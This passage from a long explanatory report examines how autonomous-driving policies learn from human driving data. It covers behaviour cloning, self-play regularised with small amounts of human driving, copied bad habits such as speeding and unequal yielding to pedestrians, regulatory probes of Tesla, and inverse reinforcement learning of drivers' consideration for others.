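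de Haan and colleagues chose experiments. They trained one network to work with any combination of its inputs switched off, then looked for the best combination, either by asking an expert about revealing situations or by running the policy and scoring the results. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoided the need for an expert by varying the starting conditions, but they tested this on two simple control tasks that are far easier than driving. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody has shown that a fix for one version of the problem carries over to another.

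### Why a good score can hide a bad driver

An open-loop test can miss both growing errors and causal confusion. It takes every scene from a human drive, so the policy never faces the results of its own actions. It also leaves the misleading clue in place, because the human's braking has already turned on the dashboard light when the policy has to decide whether to brake.

A policy can match human actions closely in tests and still drive badly. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) describes a policy, cloned from human driving, that matched the human action 97–99% of the time in open-loop tests. When it controlled one car among replayed human traffic in new scenes, it reached its destination in only 44% of cases, collided in 14% and left the road in 19%. The experiment doesn't separate the possible causes,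 which include errors that build up, causal confusion and unfamiliar scenes.

*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods more directly by using the same small network for each. The researchers tested the methods on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. With plain cloning, the network scored 32 out of 100 when the surrounding cars reacted. Its score rose to 87 after it practised in simulation with a reward for staying close to the recorded human's position and speed.

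Both versions imitated the same people, so the improvement came from practice. However, the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of practice, because plain cloning is a weak baseline. More elaborate imitation planners scored between 77 and 83 on the same test. One of them lost nearly ten points when it received more information about the car's own motion, a likely sign of causal confusion. The same kind of information helped the network that had practised.

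### Adding rewards to imitation

Waymo researchers had combined practice with imitation on a large scale some years earlier. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), they trained a policy to raise

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first part is the expected total reward in simulation, where R is the reward at each step and γ makes later rewards count for less. The second part is the log-likelihood of the human's actions, and λ sets how much imitation counts. Both parts guide the policy in situations like those in the recordings, but in unfamiliar ones, where there is no human action to copy, the policy depends mainly on the reward.

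Under a simple reward, the car lost points for being less than one metre from another vehicle, and lost more the closer it got. It also lost points when it was less than a metre inside the edge of the road, with the penalty rising to a maximum of two points at a metre or more beyond the edge. The car had to learn everything else about good driving from more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco.

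Lu and colleagues sorted scenes by difficulty, using a model that estimated how likely another Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss. In the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures (hitting something or leaving the road) than imitation alone, and about 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone, which swerved and accelerated abruptly. Imitation made the driving more natural, and the reward helped most in difficult scenes, where cloning did worst.

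Canevaro and colleagues later tried this combination on their own small network, where it scored 78 in reactive traffic. That was far above plain cloning but below their own method, which they may have tuned more carefully.

The combined method made the car safer, but its reward did not include courtesy. At the roadworks, the reward would not penalise the car for closing to within two metres of the car in front. Only the imitation term could discourage this, and only if the recorded drivers usually left more room.

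### Practising with copies of itself

In self-play, every simulated road user runs a copy of the policy. The copies begin by moving almost at random and improve together, so each one practises among increasingly competent road users. Simulation is also faster than recording human driving, which happens in real time. A modern simulator can produce hundreds of thousands of steps a second on one graphics card.

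A prominent example of self-play is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described in 2025. According to *SPACeR* (2025), it showed that self-play at very large scale can produce robust driving policies. But GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms, rather than a simple goal, to produce natural, cautious driving, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). It also varied the simulated world, for example by making some road users "blind" to others, so that safe driving couldn't depend on being seen.

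Self-play can produce habits that work well among copies of the same driving program but badly among people. If every copy drives on the left, doing so is safe, and a simple reward gives no reason to prefer the right. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that copies may also drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow, because each responds exactly as the others would.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on GIGAFLOW's ideas for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The policies learned without human driving data. They almost always turned from the correct lane and got through the researchers' test junctions without collisions, but they scored below GIGAFLOW on two standard benchmarks. They also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

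Relying on others to brake is an especially awkward fault in a car meant to drive considerately. In simulation, a copy that is penalised for crashing will usually brake when another car pushes in, so pushing in works and training reinforces it. With human drivers, the same habit is rude even if they brake in time, and dangerous if they don't.

To keep self-play closer to human habits, Cornelisse and Vinitsky added a small penalty for departing from a policy cloned from just 30 minutes of human driving. They called the method human-regularised PPO, after Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In scenes from the training set, when copies of the new policy controlled every car, they reached their destinations 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time. Self-play without the penalty did about as well, but its paths were more than twice as far from those of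 human drivers.

The results were much worse in new scenes with replayed human traffic. The regularised policy collided 15% of the time, compared with 27% for ordinary self-play and 14% for the cloned policy, though it reached its destination much more often than the cloned policy did (76% against 44%). Human data had made self-play more compatible with people, but the resulting policy still drove badly.

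### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues used the same idea with over a hundred times as much practice. They call it "spiced" self-play because it adds a small amount of human data. They trained the policy for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The road layouts, starting positions and destinations came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings of traffic.

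Each simulated road user earned 1 point for reaching its destination, lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and otherwise got nothing. The researchers kept the reward this simple so that any human-like habits would have to come from the human data.

They first cloned a policy from a small sample of drives in which a trained driver had controlled a Waymo car by hand. They then froze this policy, which they call the anchor, and trained a new one by self-play to minimise

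L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E[D_KL(τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o))]

L_PPO is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the policy learns to earn more reward. τ is the anchor, π is the policy in training, and o is what the car observes. E means averaging over the situations that the new policy gets into, and λ, the weight of the penalty, was 0.075. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

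D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a | o) log(τ(a | o) / π(a | o))

Suppose the only actions are to wait for another car or to go, and the anchor waits 80% of the time. If the new policy waits 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.19. If it waits 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.36, which adds about 0.10 to the loss once multiplied by λ. If it never waits, the divergence is infinite. The penalty is therefore mild when the policy only changes how often it takes an action, but severe when it stops taking one that people often take.

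The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes, controlling one car while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a road user in front of it. For comparison, they tested SMART, an imitation model that had also received some closed-loop training.

| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
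|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SMART | Full dataset | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut the at-fault collision rate to a third of the rate for self-play alone. This was also less than half the rate for SMART trained on the full dataset, which is about 2,500 times larger. Adding human data beyond three hours made little further difference. The remaining crashes were also milder. Serious injury becomes much more likely when a crash changes the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, which happened in 23% of at-fault collisions with self-play alone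 and 2% with human data.

However, cars trained with the human data left the road about twice as often as cars trained by self-play alone. The two versions reached their destination without a collision or leaving the road in almost the same share of scenes, 96.8% with 30 minutes of human data and 96.7% with self-play alone. The human data mainly changed the kind of failure, from hitting other people to running over the edge of the road, which is still a worthwhile exchange for everyone outside the car.

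### What the human data taught

The anchor cloned from 30 minutes of driving succeeded in only 37% of the test scenes. The new policy therefore can't have learned much from it about avoiding crashes, and had to learn that largely through practice. The anchor could supply information about how people usually behave when several kinds of behaviour would work.

The clearest example is in the researchers' videos, where the policy with human data waits for other cars to pass, while the one without it drives through narrow gaps between them. The researchers also saw the policy with human data keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and give way at junctions. These judgements come from selected videos and not from a measure of courtesy, but other results support them. Cars with human data took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone. They also stayed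 closer to the recorded driver's position along the route, with an average error of 5.6 metres instead of 13.3.

The reward helps to explain why the policy trained by self-play alone drove so hurriedly. It had no explicit bonus for speed, but each step of delay reduced the value of reaching the destination by 1%. Arriving after 38 steps was worth 0.68 points at the start, and arriving after 64 steps was worth 0.53. Human drivers usually don't mind arriving 2.6 seconds later, but the policy had a constant incentive to save that time. The penalty for departing from the anchor pulled it back towards a human pace.

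Some of the safety gain may come from driving more slowly. The researchers could have tested this by comparing the spiced policy with a self-play policy that had no human data but less incentive to hurry. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the anchor makes the policy more human-like. But the result suggests that developers can get some ordinary road conventions from a small number of examples, without writing a reward for each one. It doesn't show that the policy gives weight to other people's interests, which would require learning social preferences as well as habits.

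More human-like driving was not always safer. SMART scored 0.755 on a standard measure of realism, ahead of spiced self-play at 0.725 and self-play alone at 0.680. But even after training on the full dataset, SMART had more at-fault collisions than spiced self-play.

The advantage over SMART also nearly disappeared in the most demanding traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies separately on the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed the most other paths, such as busy merges and junctions. At-fault collision rates rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% for policies with at least 30 minutes of human data. The researchers say these policies kept their lead by the same margins, but they also report a rate of 2.7% for SMART trained on the full dataset. Self-play alone was still clearly worse, at 4.9%. Courtesy matters most in scenes like these, so the average over all 10,000 scenes, many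 of them uneventful, gives too favourable a picture.

### What replayed traffic can't test

Replayed road users move as real people once did, but they can't respond to the self-driving car. Suppose the recorded driver at the roadworks didn't leave a gap for a merging car. If the policy stops to let that car in, it still waits, because its recorded driver did. Meanwhile, the car behind follows its recorded path and may run into the back of the stopped car. The test can therefore record a collision because the policy was more generous than the recorded driver, even if it doesn't count the collision as the policy's fault.

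Tests against replayed traffic can also miss rudeness, because replayed drivers can't react to the car. A real driver may brake hard when a car cuts in. If a replayed driver doesn't brake and the two cars happen to miss each other, the test records no problem, although a person in the same place might have been frightened. A low collision rate shows that the car can avoid hitting traffic recorded on one occasion, but not how those drivers would have reacted to it.

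Policies trained against recorded traffic can become good at avoiding road users that ignore them but be less reliable when others react. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies this way, rather than against copies of themselves. In the replay test, these policies had an at-fault collision rate of only 0.2–0.3%, lower than with spiced self-play. But the rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when copies of the same policy controlled all the road users.

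The researchers also tried simulated cars that follow a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front. In the 200 demanding scenes, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8% with these cars, and from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic. With three hours of data, the rate with the rule-following cars was 3.6%, close to the 3.8% for self-play alone. The benefit of human data may therefore depend partly on the test. But cars that follow one rule don't behave much like human drivers either, so neither test establishes how the policy would perform among real drivers.

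Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would apply to public roads. They suggest sometimes replacing the copies in training with the cloned human policy, to give the car more human-like partners, and adding difficult scenes in which other road users fail to respond. Both changes would make it harder for a policy to succeed by relying on others to get out of its way.

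## What does a car learn from people who drive badly?

Recordings of human driving include bad habits such as speeding, rolling through stop signs, following too closely and failing to stop for pedestrians. Behaviour cloning doesn't distinguish these habits from good driving, because its loss depends only on the probability the network assigned to the driver's actions.

### How a copy treats a common fault

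Suppose 40% of the recorded drivers roll slowly through a certain stop sign when nobody is around, and 60% stop fully. A network that assigns a probability to each action has the lowest loss when it gives rolling 40%. If the car's software picks an action at random according to these probabilities, the car rolls 40% of the time, as people do. If the software always picks the more probable action, the car always stops, so it drives better than the people it learned from. But if 60% of the drivers had rolled, the same software would make the car roll every time.

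Speed and following distance vary continuously, so a network trained on squared error averages them. If half the drivers on a 30 mph road do 30 and the other half do 36, the network learns to do 33. The car speeds all the time, although only half the drivers did. On fast roads, British drivers are supposed to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front, which is about 54 metres at 60 mph. If the recorded drivers leave 1.2 seconds on average, the car will settle at about 32 metres.

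Open-loop tests won't catch these faults. A car that kept to 30 mph would score worse than one that copied the speeding driver exactly.

### How often people break the rules

Speeding is the easiest fault to measure, since sensors can compare a car's speed with the posted limit. Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025), in *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, used the sensors on Waymo's cars to measure the speed of traffic on ordinary streets in Phoenix and San Francisco over two dry weekdays. They counted only vehicles in free-flowing traffic, and only oncoming ones, because a Waymo that keeps to the limit may slow the traffic behind it. Depending on the city and the road's speed limit, 33–49% of drivers exceeded the limit, 10–23% by more than 5 mph and 2–8% by more than 10 mph.

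British drivers speed much more often on some kinds of road than on others. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers broke the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, and 44% did so on motorways. Only 9% did so on single carriageways with the national speed limit, which are mostly rural. A network trained on British traffic would therefore learn to speed on 30 mph roads and motorways, but not on these single carriageways.

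These habits matter most to people outside the car. Campolettano and colleagues cite estimates that a pedestrian has a 22% risk of serious injury when hit at 30 mph and a 45% risk at 40 mph. For traffic as a whole, they use a model in which a change in average speed multiplies the number of fatal crashes by

λ = e^(β(μ′ − μ))

where μ is the old average speed in kilometres per hour, μ′ is the new one, and β is 0.08. If everyone slows down by 5 km/h, λ is e^(−0.4), or 0.67, so fatal crashes fall by a third. Using a more detailed version, they estimate that full compliance on the streets they studied would save about 82 lives a year, 75 of them around Phoenix. All three authors work at Waymo, which benefits from the comparison, but the measured rates of speeding are in line with the British figures.

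Waymo studied speeding by observing other road users, and Baniodeh and colleagues gathered some of their training data the same way. A network that learned only from such observations would have many examples of speeding to copy. Waymo's own cars kept close to the limit while many drivers around them did not, so a developer can evidently stop its cars from learning to speed. The speeds alone don't show whether careful demonstrators, a fixed rule or later training kept the cars near the limit.

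Other faults are harder to count. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) reports that more than 95% of people creep through stop signs, but it gives no method for the figure, which depends heavily on how slow a car must be to count as stopped. An observer counting failures to yield has to judge whether each driver saw the pedestrian and had time to stop. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having people cross the road in the same way repeatedly.

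### Who gets to cross the road

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested whether drivers yield differently to Black and White pedestrians, using six trained men, three of each race. As each man tried to cross alone, observers counted the cars that passed before a driver yielded and timed his wait. Over 88 trials involving 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer than the White pedestrians.

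The average number of cars that pass before one stops gives a rough estimate of the chance that a driver yields. If each driver independently stops with probability p, that average is (1 − p)/p, so p is a half when one car passes on average and a third when two pass. With these illustrative numbers, a network that copied the drivers perfectly would stop for half of the White pedestrians and a third of the Black ones.

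Two later experiments support this finding, though less clearly. Seattle Neighborhood Greenways' *Social Justice in the Crosswalk* (2015) reported that White men in Seattle waited less than Black men, were passed by fewer cars, and had drivers stop further away from them. The report appeared on a campaign group's blog, so it is weaker evidence than a journal article. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* compared a Black woman and a White woman at crosswalks in a high-income and a low-income area. At the high-income crosswalk, significantly more cars drove through while the Black woman was already in the road. Denning's *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* describes an experiment with the same design that found no significant racial difference at the low-income crosswalk.

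All of these experiments used few pedestrians, so differences in how individuals walked or looked at drivers could have affected the results. Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that some American drivers yield unequally, but they don't give a rate that would apply in every city.

A driving policy can copy this bias directly only if its inputs include a pedestrian's appearance. The simplified scene descriptions that Baniodeh and colleagues used omit skin colour, but camera images show it. A network without images could still learn a version of the bias from the map if drivers in the recordings yielded less often in neighbourhoods where more Black people walk.

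Nobody appears to have published evidence of this bias in an actual driving policy, so it remains a risk rather than a known fault. Developers could test for it by changing only the pedestrian's skin colour in the camera images of a simulated crossing and checking whether the car becomes less likely to stop. They would have to check perception separately, because a car can also fail to stop for someone it hasn't detected.

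### Tesla's rolling stops and driving styles

A car can share a bad habit with human drivers without having learned it from them. In early 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops, junctions where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's recall report listed several conditions for this, including that the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Engineers had deliberately programmed the rolling stops, and drivers enabled them by choosing one of the more assertive settings. Tesla removed the feature with a software update.

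The problem of imitation is more direct in Tesla's later end-to-end system, because a network trained on ordinary customers' driving will learn to creep through stop signs if nearly everyone does. Isaacson writes that one way Tesla chose its examples was to have staff in Buffalo, New York, grade clips of human driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained on the clips they picked. The company has published little about this process, so it isn't clear whether it added extra examples of full stops, enforced stopping with a separate rule, or did both.

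Tesla also lets owners choose how the car drives. In October 2025 the styles ranged from Sloth to Mad Max, which drove faster and changed lanes more often than the Hurry setting, according to Tesla's release notes. Engineers could produce each style by training on different demonstrations, using a reward or setting limits. An owner who selects Mad Max is asking the car to hurry, so its haste isn't evidence that the network learned impatient driving from other people.

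### Red lights, wrong lanes and school zones

On 7 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, began an evaluation of traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. It covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the reports, the car ran a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. All of these cars had a person in the driver's seat responsible for watching the road, so NHTSA is also examining whether that person had enough warning to step in.

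The reports don't establish why the cars did this. Some complainants said the car displayed the wrong colour for the traffic light, which would suggest a perception fault. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. That suggests a cause specific to the junction more than a general tendency to run red lights.

At least some cars stopped completely for the red light and then went into the junction. Human drivers occasionally jump a light in this way, but copying good drivers could produce the same fault through causal confusion, although nobody has shown that this happened here. When a light turns green, the cars in the next lane usually move off too. A network that relied on those cars instead of the light would set off on red when the next lane got a green arrow.

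By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and that month it asked Tesla for evidence that could narrow down the causes. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and showing how the software classified the signals and signs, what it planned to do and what the driver did. Investigators could use this to tell whether a car misread a red light or read it correctly and went anyway. To trace a bad plan back to human examples, they would also need to know what was in the training data.

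In January 2026 Tesla told NHTSA that 8,313 records still needed manual review for possible violations (NHTSA, 2026). In March the agency extended Tesla's deadline for describing its own tests and software changes to 13 April, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations by early April. Since then there has been no public sign of a recall or of a decision to close the evaluation. The Tesla investigation that NHTSA moved to a more advanced stage in March was a separate one, about driving in poor visibility, according to Electrek.

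It is hard to tell from a manoeuvre alone what caused it. In July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man in another car. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla told NHTSA its driver-assistance system was active. Companies have to file such a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the filing doesn't by itself show who or what was controlling the car at the junction. The police were still investigating when Lambert wrote. Running a stop sign is also different from the slow rolling that is common among human drivers, and could happen because the car never detected the sign.

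There is even less evidence about Tesla's driverless taxis. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether they exceed the speed limit in active school zones, where a lower limit applies near schools at certain times. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate the allegation.

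If the allegation is true, copying is a plausible cause, because many people speed. In a 2022 survey by the American Automobile Association, which Campolettano and colleagues cite, about 35% of drivers admitted to going more than 10 mph over the limit on a residential street in the previous month. But a car might also speed past a school because its map was out of date or it missed the flashing light that shows when the lower limit applies.

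### When is an assertive car rude?

Waymo's cars once had a reputation for being too polite. In WHRO's radio interview transcript *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that when a Waymo and another car reached an all-way stop together, the Waymo always let the other go first. By late 2025 the cars in San Francisco were more likely to take their turn. People had also seen them change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno stopped one after it made an illegal U-turn.

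Waymo's Chris Ludwick said the company deliberately made its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery lorry blocking a lane. It is illegal to cross the double yellow line, but people know to pass carefully when they would otherwise hold everyone up, and Waymo's cars now do so too. Some residents disliked the change. Wilkins's *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* reports that one of them, Sophia Yen, compared a Waymo to "an aggressive, New York taxi driver" after watching two of the cars weave between lanes.

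Ludwick's argument is convincing for the all-way stop. A car that always gives way is generous to the driver opposite but holds up everyone queuing behind it, and other drivers may be unsure when it will move. Passing the lorry also resembles the case of the slow cyclist, where the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed were flexible about the lines. But his argument doesn't justify changing lanes without a signal. Signalling tells other people what the car is about to do without hindering traffic, so leaving it out is discourteous however confident the car is meant to be.

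Wilkins goes further and connects the new style with incidents in which Waymos killed a cat, struck a dog and drove through a red light into a police standoff. He gives no evidence that the change caused any of these. According to Bindley, Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, but this doesn't show that its cars drive considerately, because a car can cut in on people without hurting anyone.

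It is also unclear how much imitation contributed to the change. Waymo says the change was deliberate but does not explain how it made it. The company could have used bolder demonstrations. It could also have kept the same human recordings and changed the car's manners by adjusting one number, such as the bonus for progress that Baniodeh and colleagues used in their simulations.

### Choosing better examples

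The most obvious remedy is to record better drivers. Waymo already does a version of this, since the demonstrations used by Baniodeh and colleagues came from its safety drivers. Choosing the drivers helps with faults that set bad drivers apart, such as swerving between lanes, but less with faults that good drivers share. When almost half the drivers on a road are speeding, many of them must have clean records, and people who yield unequally to Black and White pedestrians may not know it.

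Developers can instead judge each example. One method gives good examples more weight in the loss:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of example i, and everything else is as in ordinary cloning. If a fraction f of drivers stop fully and each of their examples has weight w, while the rest have weight 1, the loss is lowest when the network gives stopping a probability of

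wf / (wf + 1 − f)

Suppose only 5% of drivers stop fully. Giving full stops a weight of 19 in training raises their probability to 50%, and a weight of 361 raises it to 95%. If the car always takes the most probable action, a weight slightly above 19 is enough. With 1,000 recordings and a weight of 361, the 50 full stops make up 95% of the total training weight, so anything odd about those 50 drivers also strongly affects what the car learns.

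If most drivers creep through empty junctions, many of the full stops in the training data probably happened for a particular reason, such as a child on the kerb or a police car nearby. The network may then learn to stop for children and police cars but learn little about what to do when the junction is empty. Developers can reduce this problem by searching the data for full stops at empty junctions, or by writing a rule that the car must stop.

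Removing violations altogether, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero, also removes examples of drivers recovering from mistakes. ChauffeurNet's policy had a similar problem because its recordings contained no collisions. If developers delete every drive in which someone enters a school zone too fast, the network loses the examples of drivers noticing the sign late and braking. Filtering by the law also removes some good driving, such as crossing a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist.

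Filtering out failures to stop would remove only part of a racial bias in how drivers yield to pedestrians. Suppose recorded drivers fail to stop for 30 out of 100 White pedestrians and 50 out of 100 Black pedestrians. If the developers delete those failures, the driver stops in every remaining example. But the network then learns from 70 examples with White pedestrians and only 50 with Black pedestrians, and the data still include any difference in how close the drivers stopped.

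Labelling keeps the bad examples but marks them as bad. The network learns p(a | s, q), the probability of each action given the situation and a quality label q, and on the road the developers always set q to "good". In the stop-sign example, the network would learn that good drivers stop and poor ones roll through, and it would use both groups to learn how junctions look and how other cars move. Labelling also needs enough good examples in each kind of situation, because the label alone doesn't show the network what a good driver would do there.

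Software can label speeding and rolling stops fairly easily by comparing the car's motion with a map. But to label a merge as courteous or not, someone has to judge how generous the gap was and whether the driver behind had good reason to complain. None of the copying experiments described so far tested whether selecting, weighting or labelling examples makes a car more courteous, so the case for these remedies rests mostly on how the training works.

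### Who decides which drivers are good?

In practice the developer first decides what counts as good driving, by choosing the drivers, the clips and the weights. Musk's instruction to look for a five-star Uber driver sets such a standard, but only passengers give those stars. A passenger may well give five stars to a driver who gets to the airport on time by closing every gap and squeezing past a cyclist, who has no say in the rating. Tesla's driving styles let the owner make part of the decision, but the owner is also inside the car.

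Regulators can overrule the developer, as the recall of Tesla's rolling-stop feature showed. Tesla had limited the feature to quiet junctions, and most drivers do much the same, but it was still illegal. The law is clearest about conduct that can be measured, and it gives little guidance on how big a gap to leave for a driver who wants to merge.

Even where the law is clear, people disagree about whether a good driver follows it. In Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025), an opinion writer praises Waymo's cars for keeping to limits that other drivers routinely exceed, and criticises New York Times reporters for listing this as a drawback. The reporters had noted that drivers who like to go slightly faster don't enjoy being stuck behind such a car. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues' standard depends on what people think drivers ought to do, so this annoyance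 wouldn't count for much if the same drivers also believe that people should keep to the limit. A developer who judged demonstrations by how few motorists they irritated would instead remove the drivers who kept to the limit.

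## Can a car learn to value other people's interests from human driving?

Recordings of traffic show what drivers did but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reasons by looking for a reward that would make the recorded driving sensible. The car then plans its own actions to earn that reward. If drivers give way partly because they care about other people's time, the inferred reward should reflect this. The method can estimate how much weight drivers seem to give others, but the same driving often fits several explanations. Someone also has to decide whether the car should be as considerate as the average driver, or more so.

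### Working backwards from actions to a reward

Behaviour cloning directly learns which action to take in each situation, while inverse reinforcement learning first infers what the driver was trying to achieve. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes an early version from 2004, in which Abbeel and Ng looked for a reward under which the expert scored higher than any other policy. They used it to learn several driving styles on a simulated highway.

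A common later version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes don't. It sets the probability that a driver takes a path τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

where R(τ) is the total reward along the path and ∝ means "is proportional to". Designers often list the features that might matter, such as speed, smoothness and distance from other cars. Training then finds the weights on these features that make the recorded paths most probable. If 80% of drivers at the roadworks leave a gap and 20% close up, leaving a gap is four times as likely, so its reward must be higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

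A learned reward can be useful where a copied action would be wrong. A loaded lorry that braked when a car did would stop too late to let anyone in, but if it planned for the same reward as the car, it would start braking earlier. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that learned rewards may carry over between different robots for this reason.

However, the method treats people's choices as evidence of what is worth doing, so it can't separate bad habits from choices made for good reasons. If most of the recorded drivers exceed the speed limit, the inferred reward will probably favour speeding, and the car will plan to speed even on roads that the recordings don't cover.

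### Why many rewards fit the same driving

Infinitely many rewards make the drivers' behaviour optimal in any set of recordings. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, points out that one of them is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good, including whatever the drivers did. The maximum-entropy formula excludes this reward, because a zero reward would make closing the gap as likely as leaving it, but many others remain.

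Suppose giving way at the roadworks delays a driver by 2 seconds, while closing the gap delays the merging driver by 5. Suppose also that the reward subtracts a points for each second of the driver's own delay and b points for each second of the other person's, so giving way scores −2a and closing the gap scores −5b. To match the 80% of drivers who give way, 5b − 2a must equal 1.39, and many pairs of weights satisfy this. The table shows three of them and what each predicts at a second merge, where giving way delays the driver by 4 seconds instead of 2.

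| Weight on own delay (a) | Weight on the other's delay (b) | Give way at a cost of 2 seconds | Give way at a cost of 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 80% | 35% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 80% | 7% |

Only the second merge can distinguish these drivers, so more varied recordings help, as long as the designer has listed the right features.

Motives that usually lead to the same action are harder to deal with. A driver may leave a gap out of concern for the person merging, or just to avoid a scraped door. But when someone is waiting in a side road and can't hit anybody, a car that had learned only to avoid scrapes would drive past, while one that had learned to value other people's time might stop to let them out.

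### How much weight to give someone else

Psychologists express social value orientation (SVO), the weight someone gives to others' outcomes relative to their own, as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × other's outcome

At 0°, only the person's own outcome counts, which psychologists call egoistic or individualistic. At 45°, both outcomes count equally (prosocial), and at 90°, only the other person's counts (altruistic). At −45°, the person is competitive and counts the other's loss as a gain.

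In the merge above, the driver who gives way loses 2 seconds and the other person gains 5. The utility of giving way is 5 sin φ − 2 cos φ, which is positive when tan φ is above 0.4, or φ is above about 22°. That utility is −2 for an egoistic driver, about −5 for a competitive one and about 2.1 for a prosocial one. The three rewards in the table correspond to angles of 90°, 34° and 28°. Giving way has positive utility at all three angles, but the first driver ignores his own time completely, while the third values it almost twice as much as the other person's.

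The formula is simple enough to put into a planner, but it leaves out a lot. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about himself and little about others, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. It also argues that drivers usually can't see one another's goals, so they can consider only what they can infer, such as safety and comfort. The merging driver's five seconds look the same from outside whether she is on her way to a hospital or just going for a drive.

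Giving way to one driver can also delay the people behind. Suppose giving way delays each car behind by 2 seconds, and "other's outcome" means the total for everyone else. With one car behind, the others gain 3 seconds in total, and giving way is worthwhile only above about 34°. With two behind, they gain 1 second, and the threshold rises to about 63°. With three behind, they lose 1 second, so even a perfect altruist should keep going.

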